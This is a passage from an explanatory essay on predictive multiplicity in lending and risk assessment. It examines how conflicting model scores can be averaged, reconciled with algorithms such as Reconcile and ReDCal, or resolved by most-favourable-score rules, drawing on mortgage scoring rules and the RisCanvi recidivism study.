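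Averaging helps most where models disagree, so it can help some groups more than others. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared single neural networks with ensembles of ten on face photographs and chest X-rays. The ensemble was 2.2 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether someone was at least 40, but the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions also grew by 2.2 points. Other gaps hardly changed, and a few narrowed. On the X-rays, the gains in accuracy and the changes in the gaps were both much smaller.

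To test the explanation, the researchers built a task in which networks distinguished T-shirts from shirts. Each example in one group contained two different pictures of the same type of garment, while each example in the other contained the same picture twice. Different networks could rely on different pictures in the first group, so they disagreed more there, and averaging improved the results only for that group.

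Setting a separate threshold for each group brought the gap between men and women back to the level of single networks while keeping the accuracy gained by averaging. An American lender probably can't use that remedy because it isn't allowed to consider sex, but before adopting averaging it can measure whether doing so widens a gap.

### Averages of calibrated scores

Averaging can also spoil calibration, the match between scores and frequencies. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if one forecast gets all the weight. The table shows why, using an imaginary population with equal numbers of the four kinds of borrower. One model uses only income and the other only payment history.

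| Income | Payment history | Share who repay | Score from income | Score from history | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| High | Poor | 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Low | Good | 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Low | Poor | 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both models are calibrated. Among people with high incomes, for example, 70% repay (the average of 90% and 50%). But among people with a mean score of 0.70, 90% repay. These people have two separate points in their favour, and averaging treats the second as if it only repeated the first. High and low mean scores are both too cautious, which forecasters call a lack of sharpness.

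Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through a curve based on the beta distribution and fitted to past outcomes. The curve has two parameters, and when both equal 1 it leaves the average unchanged. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, the method works whether or not the original forecasts are calibrated, and the same fitting procedure can also be used to set the weights of the average.

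Recalibrating the mean score could change the decision for the loan applicant, whose mean of 0.49 is close to the threshold. Averaging calibrated scores pulls them towards the overall repayment rate, so recalibration generally moves the mean away from that rate. If most past borrowers repaid, it would probably lower the applicant's score and support the refusal. If fewer than 49% repaid, it would probably raise the score, perhaps to 0.50 or more. A lender that uses the mean should therefore recalibrate it before comparing it with the threshold.

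In practice, averaging often improves calibration. Schweighofer and colleagues found that their ensembles were better calibrated than single networks on every dataset. This is consistent with the theorem, because averaging spoils calibration only when the models are already calibrated. Single neural networks often give scores that are too close to 0 or 1, and averaging makes them less extreme. A lender can check whether its average scores are well calibrated by comparing them with past borrowers' repayment records.

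### Ensembles that sometimes decline to predict

Averaging the scores or taking a vote produces an answer even when the models are almost evenly split. Some researchers therefore allow an ensemble to abstain. The decision-maker must then settle the case another way, usually by giving it to a person.

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) use a statistical test to decide when to abstain:

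1. Train several models that differ only in something random, such as the seed.
2. Count how many models favour each outcome.
3. Calculate how often a majority at least this large would occur if each model were equally likely to favour either outcome.
4. Follow the majority if the answer is 5% or less, and abstain otherwise.

With five models, the ensemble always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. The lender in the example would therefore need more models to use this test on anyone. With ten models, the majority has to be at least nine to one, and with 20, at least 15 to five. If the applicant's split of 60% to 40% persisted as the lender trained more models, the ensemble would need slightly more than 100 models to pass the test.

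The table gives results for five datasets when the models differed in their random seeds. The researchers drew 24 single models and 24 ensembles of each size. The first column of figures shows the share of people about whom at least two single models conflicted.

| Dataset | Single models conflict | Abstention with 10 models | Abstention with 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
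| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Adult (census income) | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Seizure detection | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

No two of these ensembles made opposite predictions about anyone. But one could abstain on a person while another made a prediction, so chance still had some influence on who got an automated decision. Results were worst on the German dataset, probably because it had only 800 records. The main benefit was consistency, because ordinary ensembles that never abstained were hardly more accurate than single models. In the Taiwanese data, for example, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 82.2%.

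The test limits the chance of contradicting the prediction that most such models would make, but that prediction may be wrong. Black, Leino and Fredrikson say explicitly that they are trying to predict the majority prediction, which is different from predicting the true outcome.

Cooper and colleagues use self-consistency, the probability that two models give a person the same prediction, to decide when an ensemble should abstain. They train 101 models, each on its own random resample of the data, and abstain if self-consistency is below 0.75, so a prediction requires a majority of at least 87 to 14. The loan applicant's self-consistency is 0.4, so the ensemble would abstain. With only five models, all five would have to agree for the ensemble to make a prediction.

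This standard can leave a large share of people without a prediction. When Cooper and colleagues used random forests on the COMPAS rearrest data, almost half of the defendants fell below it. So they also tried a two-stage version, which first combines models into ensembles and then checks whether the ensembles agree. This version abstains less often but makes more mistakes. In an older version of the Adult census data, single random forests misclassified about 17% of people. The simple version misclassified about 8% of the people it made predictions for, and the two-stage version about 14%.

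These lower error rates partly reflect the removal of difficult cases. The simple version's predictions would have been wrong for nearly 40% of the people on whom it abstained. That is a good reason not to rely on a narrow majority, but it also means that whoever decides the remaining cases gets those for which the data are least informative.

Cooper and colleagues also report that, in almost every dataset, error rates differed very little between groups once they took the models' inconsistency into account. They conclude that many published findings of unfairness may be artefacts of testing too few models. However, on 244,107 mortgage records from New York in 2017, the two-stage version widened the gap in false negative rates from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. The rate fell from 10.1% to 8.0% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% for everyone else.

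### When the models agree and are wrong

Models can make the same mistakes, which is a serious problem for any method that treats agreement as a sign of reliability. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 versions for each dataset and type of network. Those 50 versions differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Almost all were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but the share of images on which they didn't all agree ranged from 1.2% for one type of network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

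The researchers then built ensembles of two, five and ten networks that predicted only when every member agreed. They measured stability as the share of an ensemble's predictions that another ensemble of the same size would also make. For one type of network, ResNet50, stability on abdominal CT scans rose from 95.9% for single networks to 97.5% for ensembles of ten. On breast ultrasounds it fell from 90.0% to 87.9%. The measure penalises ensembles because it doesn't count a prediction as stable if the second ensemble abstains. The ultrasound dataset was also very small, with 546 training images and 156 test images.

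On chest X-rays, any two networks of the same type agreed about 97% of the time, although each was wrong about 17% of the time, so most of their mistakes must have been the same. Requiring unanimity did little to catch these shared mistakes, which Lockfisch and colleagues attribute to biases common to all the networks. A hospital that sent only disputed X-rays to a radiologist would miss them. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't help either, as the variance formula shows.

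More accurate networks sometimes reduced conflict without any averaging. When the researchers replaced a small network with a larger one, accuracy on retinal scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 versions agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed. This is some evidence that greater accuracy doesn't usually come with more conflict, at least for networks that are already large.

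### How American mortgage lenders combine three scores

American mortgage lenders routinely combine conflicting scores. Three credit bureaus keep separate records on each borrower, and a scoring formula applied to each record can produce three different results. The rules come largely from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Fannie Mae accepts only one method, known as "middle or lower then lowest":

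1. If a borrower has three scores, take the middle one.
2. If a borrower has two, take the lower one.
3. If several people are borrowing together, take the lowest of their individual results.

The outcome is the loan's representative score. Freddie Mac has recommended the same method.

Different decisions about the same loan can call for different ways of combining scores. Under Fannie Mae's *Determining the Credit Score for a Mortgage Loan* (2025), the representative score affects the price of the loan. It also determines eligibility when a person, rather than Fannie Mae's software, assesses a single borrower's application. For most joint loans, eligibility depends instead on the average of the borrowers' middle scores. A couple with middle scores of 700 and 620 would count as 660 for eligibility and 620 for the price.

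Whether a borrower qualifies can also depend on how many scores are available. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* sets no minimum score for loans that its own software assesses, because the software considers other risk factors. But loans that a federal agency insures or guarantees need a representative score of at least 620. A borrower with scores of 605, 625 and 690 would qualify with the middle score of 625. If the bureau with the highest score had no usable record, the lender would have to use 605, the lower of the two remaining scores, and the borrower would not qualify.

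This case differs from the loan applicant's because the bureaus' scores come from different data. A debt may appear in one bureau's records but not another's. This is a good reason to take the middle score, which limits the damage from a serious error at one bureau. The borrower can also ask the bureau to correct the error, but when equally accurate models disagree about the same record, the applicant may have nothing to correct.

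The choice of scoring formula is becoming another source of conflicting scores. In September 2026 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, opened one newer formula to all lenders that sell loans to them, as Once (2026) reported in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*. The agency plans to finish introducing a competing formula by September 2028, according to Once's *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (2026). A borrower's score will then depend on the lender's choice of formula as well as on the bureaus' records.

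The agency is also considering whether two bureaus would be enough. Sinnock (2026) reports in *Pulte* that the bureaus' trade group says three reports protect the industry. Whalen (2026), in *Pulte's VantageScore push misses the real fix*, argues that letting lenders choose the number of reports would force the bureaus to clean up their data and score people more consistently.

Finkelstein (2026), in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*, reports that analysts at Bank of America Securities think using two bureaus raises consumers' scores whichever formula the lender uses. Under the present rule, though, the lower of any two scores can never exceed the middle of all three, so any rise would have to come from a different combining rule or from changes in the scores themselves. As with the loan applicant, how the lender combines the scores can matter as much as the scores.

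### Objections to averaging

Averaging can hide the conflict between models. An average of 0.49 can come from five models that all gave 0.49 or from five whose scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, and a loan officer who sees only the average has no reason to look more closely at the second case. But using a single model hides the conflict even more, because the lender never calculates the other scores. A lender that averages already has them and can easily show the officer the range beside the average. The risk of hiding conflict is therefore a good reason to keep the individual scores, but a weaker reason not to average them.

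A decision that comes from several models may also be harder to explain. If the lender refuses the loan because the mean is 0.49, it can explain the refusal accurately only by saying that four of the models average 0.545 and the fifth brings the mean below the threshold. The reasons for the fifth model's score then matter most, even though a majority of the models scored the applicant above the threshold. If the lender uses a vote, the models in the majority may produce the same decision for quite different reasons.

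Explaining a single model's prediction is simpler and may be quicker than explaining an ensemble's, but the explanation is more likely to depend on chance and may be of little use. Black, Leino and Fredrikson calculated how strongly each fact about a person influenced each network's prediction. In the German credit data, two networks' lists of the five most important facts for the same person had 27% of their entries in common, not much more than the 20% shared by a single network's lists for two different people. A rejected applicant could have received quite different advice if the lender had used another random seed. Across the seven datasets, averaging the explanations roughly doubled their agreement on the main measures, and larger ensembles agreed more.

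The most serious objection to averaging is that it may make lenders more alike and so increase systemic exclusion, the refusal of one person by everyone in a sector. Long and colleagues prove that if two ensembles draw their models from the same training process, the chance of a substantial difference between their scores for a person falls exponentially as the ensembles grow. They present this as an advantage because it makes predictions less arbitrary. But it may also make someone refused by one lender less likely to get a loan from another.

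Averaging could make the loan applicant much more likely to be refused by every lender. If three lenders each draw one of the five models at random, the chance that all three refuse is 6.4%. Suppose instead that each lender trains its own models on the same data and uses their mean score, that the mean across all such models is 0.49, and that the random errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that all three refuse would then be about 18% with five models each, and about 93% with nearly 800 models each.

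Defenders of averaging can reply that some applicants benefit when lenders' averaged scores converge. If the cutoff is 0.5, someone whose long-run average is 0.51 would be increasingly likely to get approval from every lender, instead of depending on which models each lender happened to train. Lenders with different borrowers and records would also have ensembles that settle on different scores, so convergence is mainly a problem when lenders share data and methods.

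These replies don't help a person who is just below the threshold because of an error that all the lenders share. They also depend on the lenders having a good reason for their combining rule. If 60% of the models that lenders might train favoured this applicant, almost all large ensembles would lead to approval if they used a majority vote, but to refusal if they used the mean. A shared convention for combining scores could then determine whether the applicant can borrow from anyone.

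## Can the models be corrected until they agree?

Averaging produces a single score but does not change the conflicting models. A lender can instead treat a conflict as a sign that at least one model is wrong, use past borrowers' outcomes to find out which, and correct it.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that two models can be corrected until they agree whenever they disagree about enough people. Suppose one model gives a large group an average 0.70 chance of repaying a loan, and another gives the same group 0.40. Nobody can observe one person's chance of repaying, but the records show how many people in the group repaid. That share can't be both 70% and 40%, so at least one model is wrong about the group on average. Roth and colleagues conclude that people who accept the same data can use it to improve at least one of any two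 models that disagree widely.

This is consistent with the many studies that found widespread conflict, because those studies compared models of a fixed type, such as linear models or small decision trees. A corrected model can fall outside its original type, because it consists of the old model plus a list of adjustments for particular groups. A lender that needs a simple model may therefore be unable to use the corrected one.

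### The Reconcile algorithm

The algorithm, called Reconcile, takes two models and two tolerances. One tolerance, *d*, is the largest gap between two scores that still counts as agreement. The other, α, limits the share of people about whom the models may still disagree at the end. The steps are:

1. Using records that played no part in training either model, find everyone whose two scores differ by more than *d*. Stop if they make up less than a share α of all people.
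2. Divide them into those who get the higher score from the first model and those who get it from the second. Without this step, disagreements in opposite directions could cancel out.
3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
4. For each of these four comparisons, multiply the group's share of the population by the square of the difference. Choose the comparison with the largest result.
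5. Shift that model's scores for everyone in that group by the difference, so that their average matches the outcomes.
6. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

Suppose that for a group of 200 people, model A's scores average 0.70 and model B's scores average 0.40, and 90 of the people (45%) had the outcome. A is off by 0.25 and B by 0.05, so the algorithm subtracts 0.25 from A's score for each person. A's average falls to 0.45, and the gap between the two averages shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the true outcome rate runs from about 38% to 52%, which rules out A's original average but not B's.

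Each correction lowers the model's squared error. Within a group, the average squared error is the square of the model's average error plus the spread of its errors around that average. Moving every score by the same amount removes the first part and doesn't affect the second. Across the whole population,

fall in squared error = group's share of the population × shift²

If the 200 people were a tenth of the population, A's squared error would fall by 0.1 × 0.25², or 0.00625.

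The process must end because each correction has a minimum size. While the models disagree about at least a share α of people, one of the two groups must contain at least half of them. The models' average scores for that group are more than *d* apart, so at least one is off by *d*/2 or more. The fall in squared error is therefore at least (α ÷ 2) × (*d* ÷ 2)², or α*d*² ÷ 8. The algorithm also rounds its shifts, which reduces the guaranteed fall to α*d*² ÷ 16. Since squared error can't go below zero,

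number of rounds ≤ 16 × (sum of the models' initial squared errors) ÷ (α*d*²)

With *d* at 0.2, α at 5% and an initial squared error of 0.2 for each model, the limit is 3,200 rounds. At the end, the scores differ by more than *d* for less than a share α of people, and neither model has a higher squared error than it started with.

If there are enough records, these guarantees also apply to people outside them, with a small allowance for sampling error. The number needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, and Roth and colleagues call it remarkably small. But their formula has large constants, so with the same tolerances it takes more than 50 million records to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the models will disagree about less than 10% of people. The algorithm has worked well with far fewer records, but without that guarantee.

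A lender with more than two models could reconcile one pair after another, but in the basic version each run needs new records. Roth and colleagues therefore propose "contestable" models, each with its own permanent set of test records. Anyone, including a consumer organisation, can challenge a model by naming a group for which its average score is wrong. If the group and the error are large enough, the procedure corrects the model. The procedure adds random noise to its calculations so that repeated challenges don't fit the model to quirks of the records. This would let outsiders hold a lender to account, but the loan applicant couldn't use it to contest their own score, because one person is too small a group.

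### Results on real data

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the algorithm 4,517 times on five datasets: COMPAS, Adult, German credit, crime rates in American communities, and a newer census survey. They built pairs of models whose squared errors were within 0.05 of each other but whose scores differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. Some pairs combined different types of model, while others used one type trained on separate sets of people or separate features.

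The algorithm always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Those limits assume that each correction is as small as possible and that corrections continue until the squared error reaches zero, which can't happen when outcomes are partly unpredictable. In nearly all cases, the corrected models' test scores never differed by more than 0.2.

Behzad and colleagues describe such models as in complete agreement, but a tolerance of 0.2 is generous. Only three of the ten pairs among the loan applicant's five scores differ by more than that, and all three include the score of 0.27. The models that give 0.54 and 0.44 would count as agreeing even though they lead to opposite decisions.

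The researchers also combined whole sets of models by reconciling two, keeping one of the results, reconciling it with a third, and so on. The final model's squared error was 0.032 lower than a majority vote's and 0.012 lower than that of a model drawn at random. The comparison with voting probably overstates the method's advantage, since a vote gives only a yes or a no and squared error penalises confident mistakes heavily. They compared the method with averaging only on the crime-rate data, where averaging's squared error was 0.130 lower.

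Bad models harmed reconciliation much less than majority voting. When the researchers replaced the models one by one with random predictors, the reconciled result stayed accurate until no real model was left, while two or three replacements could ruin a majority vote. In another test, they gave one model random scores for the second-largest racial group. After reconciliation with a sound model, the faulty model performed almost as well for that group as the sound one.

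Their theorem about such groups is much weaker than this result. It applies only to groups that make up at least √(4*d* + 3α) of the population, which is 97% at the tolerances they used. Even with both tolerances at 0.01, a group would have to make up at least about 26% of the population.

The order in which the lender reconciles its models also affects the result. On the Adult data, one order gave a squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. An applicant's final score may therefore still depend on an arbitrary choice, unless the lender has a reason for the order it uses.

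### Biases that all the models share

Reconcile changes scores only where models disagree, so it can't correct a mistake they all make. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, therefore combine three methods:

- Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that disagree most. It moves the less accurate one partly towards the outcomes and partly towards the average of all the original models, and keeps the change only if squared error falls on held-out records.
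- Local patching compares a model's scores with the outcomes of the held-out people most similar to a given person. If most of the errors are in the same direction, it shifts that person's score to compensate.
- Outlier correction changes recorded outcomes that strongly contradict the models' average prediction, after which the developer can retrain the models.

If A and B were the only models in the example of 200 people, and the outcomes and the models' average had equal weight, pairwise reconciliation would move A's average from 0.70 to 0.50. This is halfway between the outcomes (0.45) and the models' original average (0.55). The method therefore loses a little accuracy to make the models agree.

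The researchers tested the methods on sets of 25 models and repeated each test ten times. They measured disagreement as the share of people whose scores from two models differed by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs. The table shows relative changes, and the baseline for accuracy is the plain average of the 25 models.

| Dataset | Disagreement, pairwise only | Accuracy, pairwise only | Disagreement, all three methods | Accuracy, all three methods |
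|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | −99.7% | +0.28% | −98.8% | +0.25% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | −99.8% | −0.73% | −99.0% | −0.74% |
| Census (moving home) | −90.5% | +0.99% | −87.7% | +0.91% |
| Census (travel time) | −96.1% | +2.58% | −95.6% | +2.42% |

Pairwise reconciliation alone removed nearly all the disagreement. The other two methods are meant to reduce shared bias, but it is unclear how much they reduced it. Haghighat and colleagues measured local error as the average distance between a person's score and the yes-or-no outcomes of 30 similar people. This error fell by 1% to 5% with pairwise reconciliation alone and by 3% to 11% with all three methods. But the measure favours extreme scores. If 60% of similar people repaid, a score of 0.6 is on average 0.48 away from their outcomes, while a score of 1 is 0.40 away. On all four datasets, a plain majority vote did better on this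 measure than any of the new methods, so the improvements are weak evidence of less bias.

Outlier correction could hide a shared bias. Suppose every model wrongly predicts default for people with an unusual work history. Those who repaid will look like outliers, and changing their records to "default" would remove the evidence that the models are wrong. The method makes more sense where the contradictory records are likely to be errors.

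Haghighat and colleagues suggest training a single interpretable model to reproduce the reconciled scores, but they report no test of this. Such a model would make refusals easier to explain, but it would again restrict the lender to one type of model, and Roth and colleagues attribute predictive multiplicity to that restriction. Several simple models might reproduce the scores equally well overall and still give the loan applicant conflicting scores.

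### Agreement is not truth about one person

Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement but not truth. They imagine forecasters who know only the date. The chance of rain might be one half every day, or God might have chosen half the days at random before time began, making rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. The weather records would look the same either way, so forecasters could all agree on 0.5 for tomorrow without being able to tell whether that was tomorrow's true chance.

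The loan applicant is in a similar position. Suppose the applicant is one of the 200 people in the earlier example, with a score of 0.62 from A and 0.27 from B. The correction lowers A's score by 0.25, to 0.37. The two scores are now 0.10 apart, and both lead to refusal. But the size of the shift came from the average outcome of all 200 people, 90 of whom repaid. If this applicant would have repaid too, the correction replaced a right decision with a wrong one, even though it made A more accurate for the group.

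Disagreement can also persist in small groups. After reconciliation, the models' average scores for any group differ by at most

*d* + α ÷ (group's share of the population)

With *d* at 0.05 and α at 1%, the difference is at most 0.10 for a group that makes up 20% of the population, but could be as much as 0.55 for a group that makes up 2%. Roth and colleagues reply that when so few people still have conflicting scores, a decision-maker can give each of them more attention.

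Models can also agree without being accurate. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that separate developers train without any coordination. One of their results concerns stacking, which trains *k* models and then fits weights to combine them. If two developers each build a stack from the same kind of data, then

expected squared difference between the stacks ≤ 4 × (squared error with *k* models − squared error with 2*k* models)

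If doubling the number of models would lower the squared error only from 0.200 to 0.199, the expected squared difference between the two scores is at most 0.004, a typical gap of about 0.06. The bound depends on how much the error would fall, not on how large it is. Eaton and colleagues give the example of a training process that almost always produces useless models but very occasionally a perfect one. Two small stacks would almost certainly both miss the perfect model, so they would agree closely and both be badly wrong.

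As with averaging, agreement between several lenders' models could also leave the loan applicant with nowhere else to apply.

### Reconciling decisions as well as scores

Closer scores don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) prove this with an example in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*. In a version adapted here to lending, nobody in one half of the population repays and everybody in the other half does.

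| | Share who repay | First model | Second model | First model after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Other half | 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first model's scores average 0.30, but half of the people repay, so Reconcile raises each of its scores by 0.20. The models now agree exactly, and the first model's squared error has fallen from 0.40 to 0.36. But at a threshold of 0.50, the first model used to refuse everyone and was right half the time. It now approves everyone who will default and refuses everyone who will repay. Real models are rarely this bad, but the example shows that a correction can reduce squared error and still make decisions worse.

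Du and colleagues propose an algorithm, ReDCal, that finds people for whom the models lead to different decisions. It first corrects the less accurate model so that its average score for those people matches their average outcome. It then groups people by the decision the corrected model leads to, and adjusts the scores in each group until their average also matches the group's average outcome. At the end, few people get clearly conflicting decisions, and the expected loss from mistakes is at most slightly higher than at the start.

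In the lending example, the original models lead to different decisions only about the half who never repay. ReDCal would lower the second model's score for them from 0.60 to 0, so both models would refuse them. But both would still refuse the other half, who would all repay, because the models never disagreed about that decision.

The researchers tested ReDCal on everyday photographs and on images of skin lesions, where the decision was whether to treat the patient. ReDCal reduced the loss from wrong decisions more than Reconcile did, but reduced squared error less.

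ReDCal ignores a conflict unless at least one model's score favours its decision by more than a set margin. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad, a score *p* favours a decision by |2*p* − 1|, which is 0.08 for the loan applicant's score of 0.54 and 0.12 for the score of 0.44. ReDCal would therefore ignore this conflict with a margin of 0.15, but not with the margin of 0.1 that the researchers used for skin lesions. A smaller margin catches more close cases but requires more records and possibly more rounds. The lender also has to specify its decision rule in advance, and the models may conflict again if it later changes its threshold.

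## Should the person get the most favourable score?

Under the most-favourable rule, a lender would give each person the best outcome that any model in the set of good models would give them. The loan applicant's score would be 0.62, and the lender would approve the loan. Three of the five models give this applicant a passing score, but one would be enough, because the lender would refuse only people whom all five models put below the threshold.

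In *Cross-model Fairness*, Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) set out the argument for giving people their most favourable score. If models are equally accurate, the developer has no reason to prefer one, so someone who does badly under an arbitrarily chosen model can ask for the one that treats them best. They compare this to the presumption of innocence and to William Blackstone's saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the models disagree, the case against the person isn't convincing, and they should get the benefit of the doubt. Marx and colleagues had already mentioned that a developer might consider giving favourable predictions to people whose predictions conflict, but they didn't recommend a general solution.

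If the developer had no reason for its choice, the applicant can ask for one, which is all that Black and colleagues demand, but the lender doesn't necessarily owe the applicant the best result available. Sokol and colleagues themselves warn that a choice of model often benefits some people at the expense of others, which they find hard to justify. They are also uneasy about cases in which one model gives a person a favourable score and the overwhelming majority don't, like a jury with a single dissenter.

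### The effect on accuracy

The rule can only turn refusals into approvals. Compared with any one model in the set, it approves at least as many of the people who would repay and at least as many of those who would default. Its effect on accuracy is therefore

change in accuracy = (newly approved people who would repay − newly approved people who would default) ÷ (all people)

Accuracy rises if more than half of the newly approved people would repay, and falls if fewer than half would.

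In *Cross-model Fairness*, Sokol and colleagues experimented with models that other people had trained and shared on OpenML, a public repository. They took 442 runs of one leading method on a credit approval dataset, 102,306 on the German credit data and 411 on the Adult census data, and grouped the models by accuracy. The most accurate models for the two credit datasets agreed about everyone in the test sample that the researchers examined most closely. Conflict rose sharply among less accurate models, and ambiguity peaked at between 40% and 90%, depending on the dataset.

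Applying the rule within each group of equally accurate models lowered accuracy almost everywhere, by up to 15%. The exception was the German data, where 70% of people are good credit risks, so approving everybody would be right 70% of the time. Models less than 70% accurate improved under the rule, and the others got worse. In the Adult data, only 24% of people have the favourable outcome, so leniency lowers accuracy much more.

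### The lowest risk score in Catalan prisons

The favourable outcome is also the more common one in Catalonia, where most people who leave prison don't return within five years. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. The tool uses 43 facts about a prisoner to assign a low, medium or high risk of reoffending. Staff and judges consider the result when deciding on parole, conditions of imprisonment and rehabilitation.

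Singh and Castillo compiled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and determined who returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They trained simple models that add up whole-number points. They required every adverse fact to raise the score or leave it unchanged, so that progress in rehabilitation could never count against anyone. They found 78 models whose error was within about one percentage point of the best they had found and differed little between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They tested these models on 1,881 people released in 2019.

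All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and average self-consistency was 91%. To show how high this is, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest value it could have taken. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about someone, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given error rate, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over everyone. If μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ, then

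average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(*K* − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [*K*(*K* − 1) ÷ 2]

If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of a single new model in the test, the bound is about 54%. The actual figure was much higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest their requirements for the models may also have limited the conflict. No rule for choosing among the 78 models can help a person they are all wrong about.

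Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk policy gives each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. In the table, a false positive is someone the method labels a likely reoffender but who didn't return to prison, and a false negative is someone it doesn't label a likely reoffender but who did return. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for reoffenders and the accuracy for everyone else.

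| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single new model | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

About 290 of every 1,000 people in the test returned to prison. Compared with the single model, the policy would wrongly label about 108 fewer people per 1,000 as likely reoffenders and miss about 41 more who did reoffend. It also had higher balanced accuracy than an ensemble, a model drawn at random for each person, or taking the highest score. Each of its scores comes from one readable list of points, unlike an ensemble's score.

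The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Labelling everyone low-risk would have been right 71% of the time, and RisCanvi does nearly that. Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, about as much as it typically varied when Singh and Castillo retrained the single model with different random seeds. The policy therefore mainly exchanged one kind of error for another and hardly improved the models' ability to tell reoffenders from other people. A single model with a higher threshold might have done just as well, but the study didn't include one.

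### Why leniency helped

Singh and Castillo say the policy succeeds partly because most people don't reoffend and the policy changes relatively few results, so most of the changes are corrections.

The other is a gap in the training data. Someone who left prison in 2017 and was back within a year could soon be recorded as a reoffender, but someone who stayed out could not be counted as a non-reoffender until 2022. The training data therefore included 1,958 reoffenders released between 2015 and 2018, but no non-reoffenders from those years. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data. Models trained on such records are likely to predict reoffending too often, and taking the lowest score partly offsets this. On the training data, the policy was less accurate than the single model, at 72.3% against 76.0%.

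Any prison service that trains a model today will have the same gap. Singh and Castillo tried leaving out the recent reoffenders, but the resulting models were less accurate.

A lender may have a similar problem if it trains on recent loans, because a borrower can default in the first year but can't finish repaying until the end of the term. Using the most favourable score might compensate for the missing successes, but the size of the correction would depend on how much the models disagree, which has no particular connection with how many successes are missing. A lender with complete records would have nothing to correct, and could lose accuracy by being lenient.

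### More models make the rule more lenient

Adding a model can never lower a person's highest score, and often raises it. Suppose the loan applicant's scores from all possible models follow a normal distribution, with the mean (0.49) and standard deviation (0.14) of the lender's five scores. The table shows the applicant's expected highest score as the lender trains more models. It also shows the chance of approval for a much weaker applicant, whom only 5% of possible models favour. That chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ with *n* models.

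| Models trained | Loan applicant's expected highest score | Weaker applicant's chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 99% |

A lender could therefore become stricter or more generous just by changing how many models it trains. The type of model matters too. Sokol and colleagues prove that the rule approves everybody if the models are flexible enough to give anyone a favourable prediction. One of their examples is a method that gives each person the outcome of the most similar past case. A developer can alter the training records to reverse almost any single prediction and still have a model that is 99% accurate.

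They recommend restricting the models first, for example by limiting their complexity or requiring a particular fact to affect the score in only one direction, as Singh and Castillo did. The lender would also have to fix the number of models in advance. Another solution is to approve a person if at least a fifth of the models favour them. With five models, this is the same as the most-favourable rule. As the lender trains more models, however, the share that favour a person stabilises, while the highest score keeps rising.

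The rule may also benefit some groups much more than others. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that in rearrest data, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Not all of these conflicts would lower a person's risk estimate, but Hispanic defendants would have far more opportunities to get a lower one, even if they were no less likely to be rearrested.

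A person's highest score is also a poor estimate of their chance of repaying. If every model is calibrated, each model's scores average to the overall repayment rate. The average of everyone's highest scores is then above that rate, unless the models always agree. A lender could use the score of 0.62 to approve the loan, but shouldn't use it to set the interest rate or forecast losses.

### Who bears the cost

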